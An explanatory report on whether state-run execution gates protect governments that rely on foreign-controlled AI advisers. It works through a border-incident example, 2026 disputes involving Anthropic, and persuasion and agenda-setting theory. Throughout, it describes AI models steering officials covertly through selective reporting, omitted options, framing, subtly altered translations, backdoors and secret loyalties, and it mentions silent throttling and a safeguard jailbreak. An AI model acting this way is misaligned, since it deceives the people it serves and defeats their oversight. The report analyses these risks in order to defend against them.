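# Can gating execution protect a state that takes advice from a foreign-controlled AI model?

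## What an execution gate does and what makes a model foreign-controlled

A foreign ministry responding to a border incident can ask an AI model for advice. An official enters the border post's reports, the relevant treaty and a question. The model returns an assessment of what probably happened and a few options, such as a protest note, a call between commanders or more troops at the post. Suppose a company in another country developed the model, and the government there cares how the incident ends. The ministry may still consider itself safe because only its own government, not the model, can send the note or move the troops.

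Some proposals for government use of AI would require each action a model proposes to pass an execution gate, a checkpoint run by the state, before it takes effect. These proposals are based on the reasoning that a state can safely use a foreign-controlled model behind such a gate. A model is foreign-controlled if another state, or a company subject to that state, can direct its training, updates or hosting.

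The ministry in the example, however, asked for advice, which can affect an official's judgment before any action reaches the gate. A model's controller is whoever can shape its output: its developer, its host, or a government with power over either. A controller might steer the advice, which means shaping it to serve the controller's interests without saying so. It could use a backdoor, a hidden behavior deliberately put into the model that appears only under a particular condition. It could also use selective framing, which misleads with true statements through the choice of what to include, omit, emphasize or offer as an option. The question is whether an execution gate protects a state against steering and, if not, what else would.

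### How a language model comes to give advice

A large language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. A developer sets these weights through training, in which software goes through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts well how a passage continues. The model can then continue a diplomatic cable convincingly, but it is a poor adviser, so the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This further training determines much of what the model will recommend, what it will refuse and which matters it will treat as open.

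The US company Anthropic uses this later training to make its Claude models conform to a "constitution" of principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The company has also disabled some tasks altogether, including help with making biological or nuclear weapons. The court noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

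Both the developer and the host, meaning whoever runs the model, shape the answers the ministry receives. The host can put standing instructions in front of every question without the user seeing them, and can filter the model's inputs and outputs.

A model's answer can be slanted without anyone intending it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a parallel case, records as undisputed that such models can depart from their developers' goals or reflect skewed judgments in their training data.

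### What the controller can still change

How much power the controller keeps depends on where the model runs and who trained it last.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can at any time replace the weights, rewrite the standing instructions, tighten a filter or treat one customer differently from the next. The ministry would still see the same product under the same name. Matthew Ferren recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that Anthropic apologized on June 11, 2026, after it emerged that its newest model, Fable 5, had been silently limiting its responses to users suspected of trying to replicate its technology. The limits were meant to protect the company's technology and had nothing to do with foreign policy, but the same mechanism would let a provider give one ministry worse answers than it gives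 everyone else. The provider may also be able to read the ministry's questions, which in a border crisis are intelligence in their own right.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights users can download and run on their own machines. If the software around the weights fetches nothing from outside, the controller can no longer alter that copy, monitor its use or switch it off. The best court-tested example of a similar situation is Claude Gov, which Anthropic supplies to US national security users without publishing the weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the deployed models are static, that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" them, and that it cannot see the Defense Department's prompts. Anthropic also cannot patch them like ordinary software. It must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers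 test before approving it for use.

A frozen copy still contains everything that training put into it, including any hidden behavior. It also goes out of date, so a state that wants a current model has to take the next version, and the controller decides what goes into that version. Running the model domestically limits the controller's influence to the versions it supplies, each of which the state can examine before accepting. With a hosted model, the state may have no chance to examine a new version before using it.

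The third case is a domestic model derived from a foreign one. A national laboratory can download foreign weights and train them further on its own language and laws, or it can train a new model on a foreign model's answers (distillation). *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) recommends that countries use open-weight and small language models tailored to national needs, and for many countries a derived model will be the practical way to have one. The original developer cannot alter the derived model afterwards. But some of the original's tendencies may survive the extra training, and the laboratory may not know what to look for because it did not choose the original training data. It will also probably return to the same foreign source when it wants a stronger base model.

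The location of the servers is therefore weaker evidence of who controls a model than it seems. Song and colleagues make a related criticism of "sovereignty as a service", the localized clouds and hardware bundles that technology firms sell to governments. They write that these products "simulate autonomy while deepening dependency".

### How an execution gate works, step by step

Two texts from 2026 describe gates in some detail. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) covers armed forces that depend on commercial models. *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) starts from a concern about processing one country's data on another country's machines. Das's text is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It expires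 in March 2027 and counts only as work in progress. Its governing principle is "Computation is not authority", which means that a machine abroad may work out what to do, but that gives it no power to make anything happen.

Put together, the two designs would take the ministry's border decision through six steps.

1. **Proposal.** The model produces a structured recommendation, for instance to send one company of troops to a named post by evening. It does not produce a command that a machine could run. Das calls the proposed operation a "Candidate Act" and attaches to it the source, the purpose, the destination and the policy that applies.
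2. **No effect yet.** The system may draft the order and prepare the message, but nothing leaves the building.
3. **Check against policy.** Software under the state's control tests the proposal against the state's rules. Does policy allow a model's output to inform a troop movement at all? Is the information fresh? Has anyone revoked the relevant permission? Wei and Shu would send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review.
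4. **Human authorization.** A designated official accepts or rejects the proposal. This step comes from Wei and Shu. In Das's draft, software can grant the authorization by itself if the conditions hold, and the permission covers one specific act and can expire after a single use.
5. **Execution.** At the last point before the order takes effect, the system compares the permission with the act that is actually about to happen. If they differ, or if the permission is missing or stale, nothing happens. Engineers call this failing closed.
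6. **Log.** The system records the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that came into play, what the humans did and how the action turned out.

Wei and Shu call the core rule "non-self-execution", which means a model's output must never directly trigger an action that is kinetic, coercive or strategically consequential. Das adds that every route to the protected effect must end at the gate or an equivalent one, because a single unguarded route, such as a file export, a second network gateway or a vendor's maintenance channel, makes the checks pointless.

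Das spends much of the draft on the objection that a gate would slow execution. Das proposes doing the slow work in advance, such as verifying machines and distributing policies, so that only a small local check remains at the moment of execution. The objection matters little for a ministry, because an official's reading and approval take far longer than any cryptographic check. It matters more in air defense or cyber operations.

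Das's draft also lists calls that send protected content to a foreign service among the acts that can require authorization. A question to a foreign-hosted model is such a call if it contains protected content. A state could therefore gate what its officials send to the model as well as what they do with the reply.

### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu's larger aim is what they call decision sovereignty, a state's capacity to keep authoritative control over six elements of an AI-supported decision. They do not treat the gate as sufficient by itself. This kind of gate secures some of the six elements but does little to secure others.

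| Element | What the state controls | What an execution gate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which kinds of output may inform which actions | Much: these are the rules in the policy check |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task, and what the fallback is | Little: this happens before a proposal exists |
| Version | When to adopt, keep or roll back a model | None: a state can keep a downloaded model, but a hosted one only as long as the host allows |
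| Constraint | Refusals, escalation thresholds, limits on use | Some: the state can add limits of its own but cannot lift the host's |
| Audit | Logs, origin of data, reviewability | Some: the log covers the state's side and not the host's |
| Action | Final approval of a recommendation | Full: this is the purpose of the gate |

The paper also lists ways a supplier can gain influence without formal command. The supplier's use restrictions can become part of the model's behavior. An update can change what the model recommends, and the threat of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power. The state may be unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed or altered an answer. Over time, officials may adapt their expectations to what the dominant model does well. None of this requires ill will. Wei and Shu regard it as the ordinary result of combining commercial management with military responsibility.

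Their remedy is to make models replaceable. Models would sit behind a layer of software that the state owns and produce outputs in a common format, so the state could exchange one model for another without losing its rules, records or chain of approval. When procuring a system, they propose testing whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

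Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual rather than experimental, and they withhold their design's internal methods as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check whether such a system performs as they describe. They call "human in the loop" too thin a safeguard, and they accept that a state can keep a human in the loop and still lack decision sovereignty if an outside supplier effectively determines the available options. This applies directly to steered advice, because an official can only approve or reject the options presented.

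### What a gate does stop

The gate is a strong safeguard against actions taken by the model itself. Current models can act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. The D.C. Circuit described the military version of this worry, a deployment in which Claude identifies a target, determines that the criteria for engagement are met and launches the strike. A working gate prevents that sequence. If a controller altered a hosted model during a crisis so that it tried to release funds, shut down a power station or order a retreat, the action would reach an official only as a proposal.

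The gate also ties each permission to one specific act, so nobody can win approval for a harmless order and then substitute a different one, or reuse yesterday's approval today. It blocks actions that the state has ruled out in advance, even when a tired official would have agreed to them. It also stops confidential files from leaving by any route it covers. If something goes wrong, investigators can use the log to find out which version of which model made the recommendation and who accepted it.

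An execution gate works even if no one knows whether the model is honest. A state can stop a backdoor from firing a missile without first finding the backdoor, which is an advantage because it is hard to learn what a model's weights contain. But the gate covers only actions that a machine or an official submits for approval, and it does not address how the official came to want the action.

### Why states use foreign models at all

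Very few states can avoid the problem by building their own models from the ground up. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examine the layers that a national AI system needs, from minerals, energy and chips to data, models and skilled people, and conclude that control of the full stack is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". Even the United States, China and the European Union, which they rank as the broadest leaders, lack full integration. Tanner and colleagues instead recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer, spreads them over several suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them.

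The distribution of computing power explains much of this. Song and colleagues, writing for the Tony Blair Institute, report that the United States hosts around 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. Only 32 countries have data centers built for AI, and about 160 depend on infrastructure abroad. In the foreword, Tony Blair calls failure to access and apply the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty, arguing that countries without them will come to depend on countries that have them. A ministry that refuses foreign advice on principle may also have to negotiate with a neighbor that gets better advice.

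Brookings, which published the report by Tanner and colleagues with a European partner, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which profit when governments rent rather than build. That is a reason for some caution about the report's case, though Brookings states that the donations did not influence the findings, and the figures on computing capacity would be hard to dismiss in any case.

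Governments have acted on the same logic. According to Song and colleagues, the United Arab Emirates obtained secure access to advanced US computing power through a partnership in which it accepted export controls and limits on its work with China. Singapore deals with both Western and Chinese suppliers to spread the risk. NATO has acquired the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled military system named after the US Defense Department's Project Maven, and Wei and Shu take the purchase as a sign that such tools are spreading through the alliance. These arrangements show dependence on foreign technology, but not that a minister or general has decided a particular question on a foreign model's advice. How often that happens is not publicly known.

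### Two disputes that made control visible

Until 2026 a government could treat the controller's power as hypothetical. Two disputes that year, both involving Anthropic, made that harder.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive suspended all access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available.

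The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that restrict the use of Fable 5 for cyberattacks, and objected that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. In a letter dated June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and the models returned on July 1. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, meaning the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

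An execution gate would not have helped a foreign government that had built its work around Fable 5, because a gate can block an action but cannot keep a service running. A good relationship with Anthropic would not have helped either, since the company opposed the order but still complied. The US government effectively controlled the model that evening. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on US models. Ferren's article for the Council on Foreign Relations warned that allies will not adopt a model if its developer can silently throttle it or the developer's government can cut it off without warning.

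The other dispute was within one country. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 it demanded a contract that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26, and within a week Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that only companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, had previously received that designation.

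The department relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that Anthropic had no back door into the deployed models. It also noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that motive is irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson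 dissented, arguing that the law reaches only subversive and deceptive acts and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch", and the district court's findings support this for copies already in use. The appeals court also considered later versions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points also apply to a foreign model that a state runs at home. The foreign case is harder in one respect, because a rival government that can direct a developer is much closer to the adversary described in the narrower statute than a domestic company in a contract dispute is.

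Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

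## Working out what the gate leaves open

An execution gate lets the state approve or reject every action, but this gives it less control when its adviser knows more than it does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's economic model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but does so only after learning enough to choose something better. A superior who has learned nothing approves the subordinate's proposal, because any other choice would be a guess. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. In the border incident, the gate preserves the foreign ministry's formal authority. But the ministry consulted the AI model because it lacked information, and in the paper's account real authority goes to whoever has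 the information.

Let E be the probability that the superior independently learns which course is best, and e the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate's recommendation prevails in (1 − E) × e of cases. If the ministry's officials know enough to judge for themselves one time in five, and the model has an answer nine times in ten, the model's recommendation settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases, even though an official signs each of those decisions.

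Aghion and Tirole also show that a rational superior checks more when the stakes are higher, and less when the subordinate is better informed or the two sides' interests are closer. A ministry will therefore do little to check a foreign-controlled model that is excellent on most topics and appears to share its aims, and a controller might let the model give sound advice for years so that the ministry checks it less.

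Overload and urgency can also weaken review. A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each, so a gate that sends every minor act to one official may weaken the review of major ones. A short deadline makes approval without investigation more likely. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose project the superior would dislike might gain by presenting it late, although the lateness could arouse suspicion.

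The model assumes that interests overlap enough for the subordinate's favorite project always to leave the superior at least slightly better off than no project would, which is why blind approval makes sense. A hostile controller could favor a project that leaves the superior worse off. An official who knew of the hostility would stop approving blindly, but might still not be safe.

### Steering an official who expects it

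*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a rational person can know that an adviser is trying to manipulate them and still act as the adviser wishes more often than full information would justify. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the results honestly. The judge initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 50 percent. By choosing the investigation well, the prosecutor obtains convictions in 60 percent of cases.

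The same numbers apply to the border. Suppose the post sends the ministry 1,000 alarms over several years, each with a chance p = 0.3 of being a real threat. An official reinforces the post only if the chance of a real threat is at least t = 0.5. The model can tell real threats from false alarms, and its controller wants the post reinforced every time, perhaps because a tense border keeps the ministry's army away from somewhere else.

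An honest model would report the 300 real threats and dismiss the 700 false ones. The controller does best by having the model report all the real threats and a share q of the false ones. After a report, the chance that the threat is real is p / (p + q(1 − p)). The controller raises q until that chance falls to t, which gives q = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)), or 3/7 here. The model then reports 300 real threats and 300 false ones. The official acts on all 600, because each report has an even chance of being true, which meets the official's threshold for acting. In general, the official acts in p/t of cases, which here is 60 percent, compared with 30 percent under an honest model.

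A stricter official does better. If the threshold rises to t = 0.8, the controller can report at most 3/28 of the false alarms and still persuade the official, who acts in 37.5 percent of cases.

| Per 1,000 alarms | Official acts | On a real threat | On a false alarm | Right decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Honest advice | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Steered advice, threshold 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 700 |
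| Steered advice, threshold 0.8 | 375 | 300 | 75 | 925 |

At the lower threshold, the official decides correctly no more often with the steered model than without any model. But the model never misses a real threat, so a ministry that judged its warning system mainly by missed attacks would find no fault with it.

The higher threshold removes three quarters of the false approvals, so a strict gate is well worth having. It also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the example, which assumes that the model can distinguish the cases with certainty. Real intelligence seldom allows that. If the best available evidence raises the official's belief to only 70 percent, an 80 percent threshold blocks action even when the advice is honest and the threat is real.

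The controller also has to know the official's threshold for acting. If a model is tuned to an official who acts at 50 percent confidence, its reports are right only half the time, so they won't persuade one who privately requires 80 percent. Keeping the threshold secret is therefore a modest defense, though a provider that can read the ministry's questions to a hosted model could probably estimate it from the follow-up questions.

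Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would get the adviser a better result with a rational listener who understands the adviser's incentives. The 60 percent is therefore an upper limit, but only if the official knows how the model selects its reports. An official who believed the model was honest would act on every report, so the controller could have the model report all 1,000 alarms.

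### Do fixed weights commit a model to a reporting rule?

The 60 percent figure depends on commitment. The prosecutor chooses the investigation before knowing the result and cannot hide or alter it. Without a similar constraint, a controller that always wants action would have the model report every alarm. The official would expect this and learn nothing from a report, so the official's belief would stay at 30 percent and the post would get no reinforcements. Commitment therefore helps the controller by making the steered advice believable.

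A downloaded model comes close to meeting the condition. Training has fixed how likely it is to give each answer to each input, and nobody abroad can change that after an incident begins. But Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the listener can see the reporting rule. The ministry cannot read that rule off billions of weights, so it has to estimate it from tests and past cases. Where the estimate is too generous to the model, the ceiling no longer holds.

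Researchers disagree about which theory fits. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) prefer a theory without commitment, because a model answers after seeing the input and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) favors Bayesian persuasion for models trained on human ratings, because that training selects, in advance, a way of producing text that people will reward. The disagreement is partly about whether commitment requires only a fixed rule or also requires that outsiders can see the rule. Frozen weights supply a fixed rule but do not make it visible to outsiders.

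The controller of a hosted model can intervene in individual cases. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyzes a similar arrangement, in which a central bank follows its official reporting rule with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader chooses. Firms see the message but don't know whether it came from the rule or the leader. Under this theory, approvals in the border example stay at 60 percent if the model follows its trained rule in at least 4/7 of cases, because the controller can make that rule honest enough to offset its own interventions. Below that share, reports are too unreliable to act on and approvals fall to zero, so a controller that understood this would intervene sparingly. The cutoff assumes that the official knows how often the controller intervenes, which a ministry using a hosted model normally would not know.

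Developers can train a model to persuade by choosing what to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for a claim and measured how far another model's stance moved on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, moved it by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. They then trained a small Llama model by rewarding it for successful persuasion. Over three rounds, its effect rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the model it had trained against, and from 1.34 to 1.67 on a Mistral model not used in training. The most common tactics were appeals to evidence, credibility and impact, and Cheng and You stress that such persuasion works "without resorting to deception". The listeners were language models and the topics came from debate collections, so the results are weak evidence of how officials would respond. But the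 experiment shows that a training reward can strengthen persuasion, and that the gain can carry over to a listener the developer did not train against.

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes a persuader model that explains its own reporting rule during the conversation instead of committing to it beforehand. A ministry should verify that explanation as it would any other claim.

### When the controller wants nothing to happen

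A controller may want the ministry to stay passive, for example because its own government or an ally caused the incident. The official starts at a 30 percent belief and holds back unless something raises it to 50 percent, so a model that never mentions a threat leaves all 300 real ones unanswered. Because the model has made no false statement and proposed no action, the gate has nothing to check and the official has nothing to refuse.

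The controller has a harder time preventing action if officials are already alarmed. Suppose the ministry starts with a 60 percent belief that each alarm is real, so without advice it would reinforce the post every time. Out of 1,000 alarms, the model can correctly dismiss the 400 false ones and also dismiss 400 of the 600 real ones. After a dismissal, the chance of a real threat is exactly 50 percent, so acting and waiting look equally good to the official. If the official then waits, the ministry acts on 200 alarms instead of the 600 that honest advice would support. Each decision to wait is defensible, and it gives the gate no proposal to examine.

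Failing closed is the right default against unauthorized action, but if the model's controller wants the state not to act, failing closed produces that result. Similarly, Wei and Shu warn that when a supplier withdraws a model, a system that stops may be safer than one that continues unchecked, but it is still strategically brittle if there is no replacement.

A state can narrow this gap by also requiring a signature for decisions not to act. The ministry could require an official to record a reason each time they stand down after an alarm from the border post. This works because the post, not the model, produces the list of alarms. It does not help where the model itself is used for the monitoring. If the ministry uses a model to pick out the worrying messages from thousands of intercepts, nobody else has a list of the messages it passed over.

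### Menus that leave out the best option

A model can leave out the best option even when officials ask for several, as they often do. Suppose it offers a protest note, a call between commanders and more troops, but omits a joint inspection of the site, which the treaty allows and which would settle the matter. The official compares the three carefully and picks the call. The gate then checks only that the call complies with policy and that the official approved it. A foreign controller that wanted more troops sent could also have the model present that option alongside two obviously weak ones.

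Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed how much power comes from making the only proposal. In their model of local votes on public spending, an official who wants a large budget proposes one figure. Voters can accept it or keep the status quo, but they cannot amend it. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the status quo.

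Suppose the border post has 20 soldiers, and the official thinks 100 would be right and dislikes an excess as much as an equal shortfall. The official will accept a plan for up to 180 soldiers, because 180 and 20 are equally far from 100. With 60 soldiers already there, the limit would be 140. If the post had been overrun and had none, the official would accept up to 200. The worse the consequences of refusing, the more one-sided a proposal the official will approve, and in a crisis those consequences tend to look very bad.

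Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the proposer can spend some money without asking than if every expense needs approval, a result they call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If every expense needs approval, voters who refuse a proposal get no services at all, and the proposer can exploit that threat. This is an argument for a ministry to prepare a tolerable fallback before a crisis, such as a standing plan to send 60 soldiers without consulting the model. Such a plan would limit what someone steering the model's proposals could extract, though it would exempt one action from case-by-case review.

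Their voting model assumes that nobody else can make a proposal and that the proposer knows what the voters want. Neither assumption fully holds for a ministry with experienced diplomats, who will think of the joint inspection themselves. The controller's power over the agenda depends on how much the ministry relies on the AI model for ideas, and it grows if officials get out of the habit of drafting options.

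The order of questions can also matter when a committee decides in stages. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that, in much of the theory, whoever sets the agenda has nearly dictatorial influence over people who vote for what they prefer at each step, but far less over strategic voters, who think ahead. The article finds that this influence is greater, even over strategic voters, when the theory allows the full range of agendas that parliaments use.

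Framing can also change the threshold. A rational official acts when the expected harm from ignoring a real threat exceeds the expected harm from responding to a false one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Suppose the model describes the consequences of losing the post at length, with accurate history and casualty figures, and gives one line to the harm from a needless deployment. If the official comes to regard a missed threat as three times worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. The official's starting belief of 30 percent already exceeds that, so the official will reinforce the post at every alarm. The controller then gets all 1,000 deployments, compared with the 600 that selective reporting could produce, and the model has said nothing false about any threat.

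### What distrust costs

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives an official a reason to keep listening to the model even when a foreign interest is at stake. It analyzes what economists now call cheap talk, in which a better-informed adviser can say anything without penalty and wants a somewhat different action from the one that suits the listener. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the adviser in effect reveals which interval the truth lies in, but nothing more precise.

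Suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The official wants a response equal to the severity, and the controller wants one that is 0.1 stronger, a bias of 0.1. Precise figures would not stay credible, because if the official took them at face value, the controller would have the model overstate severity by 0.1. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, which would give the controller a reason to inflate further. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' formulas show that the model can credibly send only two distinguishable messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The official responds with 0.15 and 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the controller wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by shifting the boundary. A bias of 0.01 would allow up to seven messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more,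 the messages would convey no information.

Even two crude messages, "low" and "high", are useful. An official who ignores the model responds with 0.5 every time, for an average squared error of 0.083. Listening to the messages cuts that to 0.031, a reduction of more than 60 percent. Ignoring the model does even more harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. In the border example, an official who disregards an honest model makes 700 right decisions instead of 1,000 and fails to respond to any of the real threats.

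Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether current models behave as the theory predicts. They gave eight models a true value, a bias and a payoff rule, and asked each for a message. By default, the models were much more informative than the theory allows. They generally reported the true value plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A listener who knows the bias can therefore subtract it. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

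The models did have the skill, however. When told how many intervals the theory permits, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. The paper also notes that vagueness would not have helped the models in this experiment, so the results do not show what they would do where it does help. The finding is mildly reassuring about ordinary models with a bias written into their instructions, but it is weak evidence about a model that a controller has trained to steer the ministry, which does not know the size or direction of the bias or which subjects bring it out.

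### What a reviewer has to know

Defenders of gating can reply that the human officials at the gate can recognize bad advice and reject it. Wei and Shu's design supports this by requiring that staff can override a model's output without disrupting the work, and can see which model, version, data and rules produced it. A reviewer with those powers is better placed to catch bad advice than one who only sees a button marked "approve".

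But a reviewer needs grounds for rejecting a particular proposal, and the grounds differ with the kind of steering. To catch a false claim about troop movements, the reviewer needs a fact from a source that the controller does not influence. Selective reporting is harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to know that 700 of the 1,000 alarms are false and that the model passes on three in seven of the false ones, and no single proposal contains either figure. To recognize an incomplete menu, the reviewer must know the missing option, and to correct a tilt, the reviewer must know its size and direction. Consulting several advisers may supply some of this knowledge, but a reviewer who already had all of it would seldom need the model.

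The reply is strongest where evidence is easy to verify once someone produces it. Aghion and Tirole call such information hard, unlike soft information, which the listener can treat only as a suggestion. They describe a superior who knows that one of the possible projects is harmful but not which one. When information is hard, the superior can refuse to approve any project until the subordinate proves that it is not the harmful one. An official could likewise refuse to send troops until the model points to satellite images, available from other sources, that rule out a routine exercise. Refusing in this way gets the ministry information it did not have. It works less well for questions that no document settles, such as what the neighboring government intends.

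Confirming every sentence of the model's assessment also doesn't test the choice of what to investigate. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor reports every result truthfully and still wins convictions in 60 percent of cases by choosing what to investigate. To test that choice, a reviewer has to name the evidence that would change the decision and ask for it, which again takes some knowledge of the subject. The 60 percent figure also assumes officials who weigh evidence perfectly, and real ones may respond to AI advice less carefully.

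Ministry officials use models for much besides advice in the usual sense, including translating notes, forecasting supplies and writing software. A translation could turn "we expect an explanation" into "we demand an explanation", and an official who cannot read the other language would approve it. The gate would then compare the approved note with the outgoing one and find them identical.

The table sets out five channels through which a controller could influence the ministry's response, and what would reach the gate in each case.

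| Channel | Example from the border incident | What reaches the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct action | The model tries to send the order to move troops | The order itself, which goes no further without authorization |
| False claim | The model reports a military build-up that never happened | A valid proposal to reinforce the post; the policy check can test how recent the information is, but not whether it is true |
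| Omission | The model passes over a real threat, or leaves the joint inspection off the menu | Nothing if no proposal follows; otherwise a valid proposal with no trace of what is missing |
| Framing | The model dwells on the cost of losing the post and barely mentions the cost of a false alarm | The action the official chose, supported by true statements |
| Flawed work product | The model's translation makes a protest note more threatening | The exact note the official approved, including the altered wording |

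## Finding out how the advice could be steered

A foreign ministry with limited staff cannot watch for every way a controller might steer the model's advice, so it should start with those already observed. Researchers have repeatedly measured political slant in widely used models. They have also found models that write less secure software when a request mentions certain groups or places. One provider announced that it would weaken some answers without telling the users who received them. A ministry would probably worry most about a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to favor one party's interests, but the public evidence for planted loyalties comes from laboratory experiments.

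| Mechanism | How it enters | Does running a downloaded copy prevent it? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant from training | Through the text the model learns from, or the developer's later training | No | Seen repeatedly in deployed models |
| Answers that depend on who asks | Through training, deliberately or not | No | Seen in deployed models, mostly in software code; cause unknown |
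| Intervention by the host | Through changes to a hosted model during use | Yes | Seen in deployed models; no known case aimed at a government |
| Backdoor | Through deliberate training | No | Shown in the laboratory |
| Secret loyalty | Through deliberate training | No | Simple versions shown in the laboratory; versions that plan for themselves are conjecture |

### Chinese official narratives

The best-known measurements of slant come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American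 models. The underlying rates for one set of questions, given in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, are less dramatic than that ratio. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed on average with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

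Kimi behaved differently in different languages, even though its weights were the same. A ministry that tested the model only in Spanish would not know how it would behave when discussing Chinese documents in Chinese.

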